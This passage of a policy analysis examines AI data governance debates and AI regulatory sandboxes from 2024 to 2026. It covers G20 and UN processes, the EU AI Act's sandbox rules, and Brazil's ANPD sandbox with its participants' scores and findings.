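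In *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, Aaronson (2024) is more concerned with the lack of international rules. Developers of large language models combine data they control with data scraped from the web, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the resulting dataset is accurate, complete or representative. Yet most AI laws and policies contain little on data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned data 76 times but barely addressed how to govern it. China had gone furthest in linking AI and data governance, by requiring lawful data sources, respect for intellectual property, consent for personal data and steps to improve data quality. Trade talks had achieved less. The text that World Trade Organization negotiators settled on in July 2024 contained no binding commitment to free data flows and nothing on AI.

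Aaronson's remedy differs from what many advocates of data governance have in mind. Shared rules would give developers certainty and access to broader data, whereas national security limits on large data sets would make models less representative. Schüür has argued that useful AI services do not need very large data sets, according to *Data first in the AI era* (2025), Digital Watch's report on a UN panel. An academic in the audience replied, in effect, that communities missing from the data may get systems that harm them. People who think governance should start with data can therefore still disagree about whether developers should get more of it.

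Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*, ask a more political question, which is whether a way of governing data shifts power towards the people it affects. They review markets, the legal line between personal and non-personal data, and strategic sovereignty as bases for governance, then models such as data trusts and cooperatives. They judge each model on four benchmarks:

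- whether it strengthens public infrastructure and public goods
- whether it includes the people affected
- whether people can contest decisions and hold someone accountable
- whether it takes responsibility for effects in other countries

The same four researchers had already proposed these benchmarks to the European Parliament in *Governing data* (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, 2022). A data set could be accurate, lawful and representative and still fail to meet them if one company kept all the benefit.

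Their article drew several replies in 2025. Hintz (2025), in *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance*, agrees with the benchmarks but argues that citizens need more control over the decisions themselves. Hintz and colleagues had studied citizen juries and similar exercises in Britain. Participants without technical training discussed data and AI in sufficient depth, and some of their recommendations influenced policy. But organisers had a lot of freedom to frame the discussion and seldom handed over the final decision. Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice?*, doubts that benchmarks mean much unless they account for the powerful interests that are pushing for unrestricted AI development and have marginalised governance altogether.

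Taylor and colleagues responded with *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people* (2025), which discusses whether the "AI wars" make data governance obsolete and how to contest its capture and current limits. The "also" in the title is a significant concession that data governance is only part of governing AI.

The best reason to set rules before a model is trained is that training is hard to undo. In the sandbox example, a hospital could delete a patient's record so that later analyses omitted it. But the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data points out that once a developer has trained a model on the record, removing its influence can be difficult or impossible.

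But rules on data do not control how people use a system. Hintz gives the example of governments that use AI to find benefits fraud instead of tax evasion, a choice that better training data would not change. Better data would not replace the checks in Manaus either. A record of the training data might show that every scan came from a modern X-ray machine, a useful warning, but only a local test would show how many cases the system misses. These examples support Verhulst and Schüür's combined approach more than any claim that governing data is enough.

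### Provenance, consent, copyright and payment

Suppose the developer in country A now wants to improve its system and asks the Manaus hospital for 50,000 old scans with the radiologists' reports. Brazil would want to know where the existing training data came from. The patients agreed to a diagnosis, which is different from agreeing to help build a commercial product. The hospital or the radiologists may hold rights in the reports. Someone also has to decide whether the hospital gets money, a cheaper system or nothing.

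Rossini's two briefs to the G20 leave open the questions on which governments, companies and the people who supply the data are most likely to disagree. Lara and Rossini name privacy and transparency as subjects for common standards but do not say what a developer would have to disclose or when it would need consent. They also do not discuss copyright in training data or payment for that data. Rossini, Escalona Reynoso and Chaduneli call for clear responsibilities when governments use data from private organisations but do not propose terms.

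The Global Partnership's brief is more specific. It proposes keeping records of where data came from, its licence terms and how people later changed it. Creators could be paid through voluntary, collective or statutory schemes, and trusts or cooperatives could negotiate for whole communities. The brief also proposes minimum standards for the workers who label data, many of whom have insecure contracts and low pay. It distinguishes training data, which a model may retain, from the prompts users later enter, which are easier to delete. It does not specify how much anyone would be paid or who would make a foreign developer pay.

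Rossini has spoken on the subject elsewhere, including on the panel in the Datasphere Initiative's *How does data impact responsible AI?*, so the briefs may not contain all of Rossini's views. The Initiative's *6 reasons why Data matters for AI*, an organisational post that Rossini did not sign, covers biased data and privacy but not copyright or payment.

### The G20 and the UN since 2024

At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, G20 leaders connected safe AI with human rights and data protection. They had used similar language in New Delhi in 2023, before the T20 briefs existed. South Africa, which held the presidency in 2025, set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. Its subject resembles Lara and Rossini's first recommendation, but many others were asking for the same thing, so this is not evidence that their brief prompted it. The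 task force did not create a system of mutual recognition for AI.

The UN has a more sustained process. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked for a working group on data governance, which now has 27 governments and 27 non-state members. The group's four topics are principles, interoperability, sharing the benefits of data, and secure data flows. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the United States argued at the first meeting, in May 2025, that data governance belongs at the national level and that the group should share information and build skills instead of writing universal principles. This position fits Arner and colleagues' view that the major powers want different things.

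The group's early work on interoperability raised much the same worries as Lara and Rossini. A summary of 31 contributions warned that common rules could lower data protection standards and concentrate markets further, and it pointed to forms of cooperation that do not require full harmonisation. A later draft of the group's progress report, quoted by the Global Partnership, connects AI to "data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability" and calls for coordinated governance of both. The Global Partnership's chief executive, Claire Melamed, is one of the group's vice-chairs, so the organisation is not a neutral observer.

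The work has taken longer than planned. The group intended to hold its sixth meeting in April 2026, but UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, listed it for June. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* lists a further session for 4–5 November 2026, with the progress report still in preparation. The group works by consensus, and if members cannot agree, the chair is to describe the disagreement in a note. The report could therefore record the dispute over national control without resolving it.

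## AI sandboxes and public oversight, 2024–2026

*Agile Governance for an Agile Future*, Rossini's third G20 proposal of 2024, is about regulatory sandboxes for AI. T20 Brasil published it, and the Datasphere Initiative credits it to Rossini, Giovana Carneiro and Thiago Moraes. They wrote it for governments that wanted to test AI systems under supervision but mostly had little experience doing so.

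### Supervision before exemption

Rossini, Carneiro and Moraes first recommend that AI sandboxes focus on supervised, responsible innovation and treat relief from rules as secondary. They accept that experiments need some leeway but want oversight and human rights protection to limit it.

Their second recommendation, to learn from privacy regulators, helps explain the first. A financial regulator can waive a licence for the length of a test. Companies don't usually need a licence from a data protection authority, so the authority has less to waive, and its sandbox mainly helps them build privacy into a product from the start. The UK regulator's sandbox admitted some AI systems and informed its guidance on AI and data protection. Norway, France and Colombia set up sandboxes specifically for AI, although the Initiative later listed the years of operation of Colombia's sandbox as "uncertain".

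Privacy regulators are an incomplete model for AI oversight, because many of the harms AI can cause have little to do with personal data. An authority may know exactly how a medical chatbot handles patient records and still be unable to tell whether the chatbot's advice is dangerous.

The third recommendation is that G20 countries cooperate on designing and running sandboxes. They could do this through an existing network of regulators or the Initiative's own Global Sandboxes Forum. The Forum is a natural suggestion from a co-founder of the Initiative, but not a disinterested one. The three mostly propose exchanging experience. Companies would like more. One person the Initiative consulted for a later report hoped that regulators around the world would accept the results of a single sandbox, a form of mutual recognition.

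### Liable but not fined

Article 57 of the EU AI Act is the brief's main example of the balance it recommends. Companies in a sandbox remain liable under ordinary law for damage to third parties, but authorities cannot fine them for breaching the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith. Rossini, Carneiro and Moraes think this assures companies that the sandbox is not "a trap for auditing and fining".

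Suppose a company tests software that ranks job applicants, and the software turns out to mark down people who have taken parental leave. The regulator can make the company fix the fault or stop the test, but it cannot fine a company that has followed the plan. A rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination. The company would lose its protection from fines if it ignored the regulator's instructions about the fault.

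To hold the company liable, an applicant has to know what happened. Someone who receives a standard rejection letter may never learn that software ranked the applications, let alone that the software was being tested. Continued liability therefore protects people much better if the company has to tell them about the test.

The European Commission's first draft of the law, in 2021, already kept participants liable for harm to third parties and preserved regulators' corrective powers. The protection from fines came later, so on this point the final law gives companies more leeway than the draft did. The brief is therefore not quite right to present the liability clause as a sign that EU lawmakers moved from an early focus on innovation towards safeguards.

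### Brazil's sandbox

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began preparing an AI sandbox with a public consultation in October 2023. Moraes co-wrote the consultation paper, *Consulta à Sociedade* (Guedes and Moraes, 2023), and Digital Watch's *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries* lists him as working at the authority. He also co-wrote the brief, so its praise for the ANPD's preparations is partly praise for his own work.

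The ANPD called for applicants on 27 June 2025 and published its selection on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*. The application form on gov.br, the Brazilian government's website, asked what data each project would use, where it came from, how good it was and how the company would delete it. Applicants also had to show that they could collect the data.

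Six companies passed. In its *Resultado final do Edital*, ANPD awarded the three places to Metatext (17.24 points), Synapse AI (16.33) and IA Greenworld (14.10). By the time testing began in March 2026, Greenworld was no longer on the list and Prevvine, which had placed fourth with 14.00, was taking part.

Synapse's software manages passenger flows on railways, Prevvine's is a medical system built on large language models, and Metatext's is a security platform for AI agents and generative AI. A University of São Paulo team tests all three products in six cycles and ends each cycle with a written opinion to guide the next. ANPD wants to have consolidated regulatory suggestions after the sixth cycle, according to its *Metodologia de Testagem*.

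The first cycle was only preparation. ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* records three rounds of adjustments before Prevvine's system worked with HarpIA, the university's tool for evaluating language models. Synapse needed a secure connection to a dedicated university machine, with fixed times for sending data. Metatext had to narrow what it would test before it could take part.

For the medical system, the team recruited five health professionals from different parts of Brazil, each of whom would enter 30 prompts. Those 150 answers should reveal common faults but could easily miss rare ones. If the system gave a dangerous answer once in every 500 prompts, and the prompts were independent, there would be about a 74% chance that none of the 150 answers would be dangerous.

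In the second cycle, the university team scored the companies using a framework based on UNESCO's recommendations, with 100 points spread over seven areas such as human rights, bias, transparency and security. The companies had scored themselves in the first cycle, and Prevvine gave itself 89. *Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Prevvine's score fell to 60 when outside reviewers applied the same framework. Part of the drop may reflect missing paperwork rather than a worse product, but a 29-point gap is a good argument against relying on self-assessment.

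The ANPD let Synapse continue on conditions, even though its score of 45 was below the stated minimum of 50. There is a case for this, since a regulator learns little from a sandbox that keeps only the companies already doing well. But if companies can miss the minimum and continue, it serves only as a warning. The decision will look better if the conditions are specific and Synapse has to meet them before it handles more passengers' data.

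### What the tests showed about data

In the clearest finding so far, the reviewers decided that data Prevvine had described as anonymised was only pseudonymised, meaning that someone could still work out who the people were. The same was true of FutureFlow's coded bank records in Britain. Brazilian data protection law exempts properly anonymised data but applies in full to pseudonymised data. According to Rijo, participants in the third cycle must prove that their controls against re-identification work.

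Metatext's case is harder. Banks send it customer data that is supposed to be anonymous, and the testers need to check that it stays anonymous throughout processing. Some of the data is unstructured, which makes it harder to anonymize than a spreadsheet with a column of names to delete. For example, a customer's message that mentions a rare illness, an employer and a small town may identify the writer to anyone who lives there, even if it contains no name.

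One way around the problem is to test on synthetic data, meaning invented records that resemble real ones. The ANPD found that participants needed guidance on how to make such data and plans a protocol for it. The protocol may be one of the sandbox's more useful products for companies outside it.

The ANPD's technical form covers data flows, indirect identification and transfers abroad. It has no separate question about an underlying model's training data, beyond a link to the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model. The sandbox has therefore revealed more about the personal data these systems process than about their training data, which is what people who want AI governance to start with data care about most.

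### Thirty-one sandboxes or ninety?

The Initiative has published two surveys of AI sandboxes. Neither lists Rossini on its team, so the findings are best credited to the organisation.

The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) draws on documentary research, expert consultations and off-the-record events. It identifies 66 sandboxes on data, AI or technology, including 31 national AI sandboxes. The Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) draws on a growing database of 263 sandboxes of all kinds, further desk research and a session with experts in April 2026. It counts 90 AI sandboxes and describes this figure as an update of the earlier 31.

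| | January 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI sandboxes | 31 | 90 |
| Countries | 23 | 39 |
| Level | National only | 72 national, 11 local, 7 multi-country |
| Role of AI | Stated focus | Main focus, or one of several technologies tested |
| Regulatory | 24 | 49 |
| Operational | 2 | 23 |
| Hybrid | 5, including uncategorised | 18 |

The second survey includes local and multi-country sandboxes, general technology sandboxes that also test AI, and some projects that do not call themselves sandboxes, so its higher count does not show that AI sandboxes have almost tripled. The survey's earliest entry is a computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2015.

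The Datasphere Initiative also gives launch dates, which allow a fairer comparison. Under the new definition, 69 of the 90 sandboxes already existed at the end of 2024, so the total grew by about 30% between then and May 2026. Seventeen sandboxes launched in 2024, 13 in 2025 and eight in the first five months of 2026, so the number is growing steadily without clearly accelerating.

The breakdown by type is less reliable. The 2025 report lists two operational sandboxes in its text but labels four as operational in its table. The 2026 launch notice, Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026), lists 46 regulatory, 15 operational and 13 hybrid sandboxes, a total of only 74. In both surveys, though, most of the AI sandboxes found are regulatory. The team points out that companies and public bodies may run operational sandboxes internally without publicising them.

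Cooperation between countries, the brief's third recommendation, is still rare. The Initiative warns that its seven multi-country sandboxes are not necessarily cross-border, because companies from several countries can join a programme without their regulators coordinating. Its best example of coordination on AI is a partnership between the British and Singaporean financial regulators that includes joint testing.

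### The rules in Europe and Brazil

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others. EU legislators have since moved to postpone the date, but the requirement remains. The Initiative's map for July 2026 shows AI sandboxes in 14 of the 27 member states. Fewer than 14 may have one that meets the Act's requirements, because the map includes general technology sandboxes. However, the map leaves out multi-country sandboxes, which might help some of the other 13 states meet the requirements.

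Rossini, Carneiro and Moraes criticised Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, because it provided for sandboxes without defining them or explaining how to run them. The Senate passed a revised version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Brazil still had no federal AI law when the law firm TozziniFreire published its 2026 review, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, September 2026) still referred to AI bills in Congress.

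The ANPD did not have to wait for the bill because its sandbox rests on a 2021 law on start-ups, according to *Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. That law already defines a sandbox as a set of simplified conditions under which companies receive temporary authorisation to test new products. This definition is closer to the relief from rules that the brief recommended governments treat as secondary.

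In February 2026 another regulator, Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine, adopted a resolution that limits AI to supporting doctors, who still make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. A company like Prevvine has to satisfy the council even if it does well in the ANPD's sandbox.

### Who benefits, and how would anyone know?

Critics of sandboxes worry that participants will capture the regulator. The Datasphere Initiative reports that participation has become something of a "badge of honor" and may give companies early insight into future policy. The Initiative also encourages companies to see sandboxes as a chance to shape emerging standards. One contributor to the report runs NayaOne, which sells sandboxes as a service. The Initiative's proposed safeguards include sound eligibility criteria and publishing results. Brazil's use of outside reviewers is probably a better safeguard,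 since it has already changed a company's score.

Sandboxes also offer very few places. Brazil's took three companies, and a French sandbox for AI in public services took eight projects. The small numbers matter less if everyone else can use the lessons, which is why secrecy is a serious objection. In the 2025 survey, only five of the 31 national AI sandboxes had reached the stage of publishing a report, largely because 11 had not started testing and 12 were still running. Two had finished without reaching the publication stage.

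Companies worry about exposing trade secrets. Rossini, Carneiro and Moraes reply that British and Norwegian regulators have published regular reports without deterring participants, and the Norwegian regulator has also used podcasts and webinars. The ANPD's reports support their argument, since the agency has disclosed failing scores and a mistaken claim about anonymity while all three companies were still taking part.

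The number of sandboxes shows that governments like the idea, but evidence that they work is limited. *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that sandboxes can reveal risks early and improve rules before regulators apply them widely. This is plausible, but neither of the Initiative's surveys compares participants with similar companies that stayed out. The 2026 survey found that products often struggle to move from a sandbox into ordinary use, especially in another country.

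The ANPD's method is better than most in this respect. It requires a baseline for each indicator and a new value in each cycle, and it tracks paperwork produced, risks reduced and lessons for regulation separately. This should show whether the three products improve, but not whether they would have improved without the sandbox. With six approved applicants, there are too few rejected companies for a useful comparison.

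Sandboxes are harder to use for general-purpose models. A sandbox is most useful before a product reaches the public, but large language models are already in wide use, and a company that builds on one usually cannot inspect or change it. On its form, the ANPD asks whether such a service updates automatically, for example from version 4.5 to 4.6, and whether the company gets advance notice. An unannounced update could change how a chatbot behaves after it has passed its tests.

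A sandbox can still test how a particular company uses a general model, which is where many harms occur. Singapore has gone further with a sandbox for methods of evaluating generative AI, which could help people test models already on the market. But neither kind of sandbox gives a regulator power over a model developer that chooses not to take part.

### A public voice in government purchasing

A government buying AI can refuse to sign the contract, which gives it leverage that a voluntary sandbox does not. Rossini is working with the AI policy researcher Merve Hickok on a project that aims to give citizens and civil society a say in how governments buy AI and oversee its use.

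Affected people have had little part in sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative acknowledges that they have largely been arrangements between business and government, and it plans a separate study of civil society's perspective. Government purchasing could involve the public more directly. For example, if a state railway wanted to buy software like Synapse's, passenger groups could read the sandbox results before the railway signed, ask why the product had scored 45, and press for a contract that lets the railway cancel if passengers' data is not properly protected.
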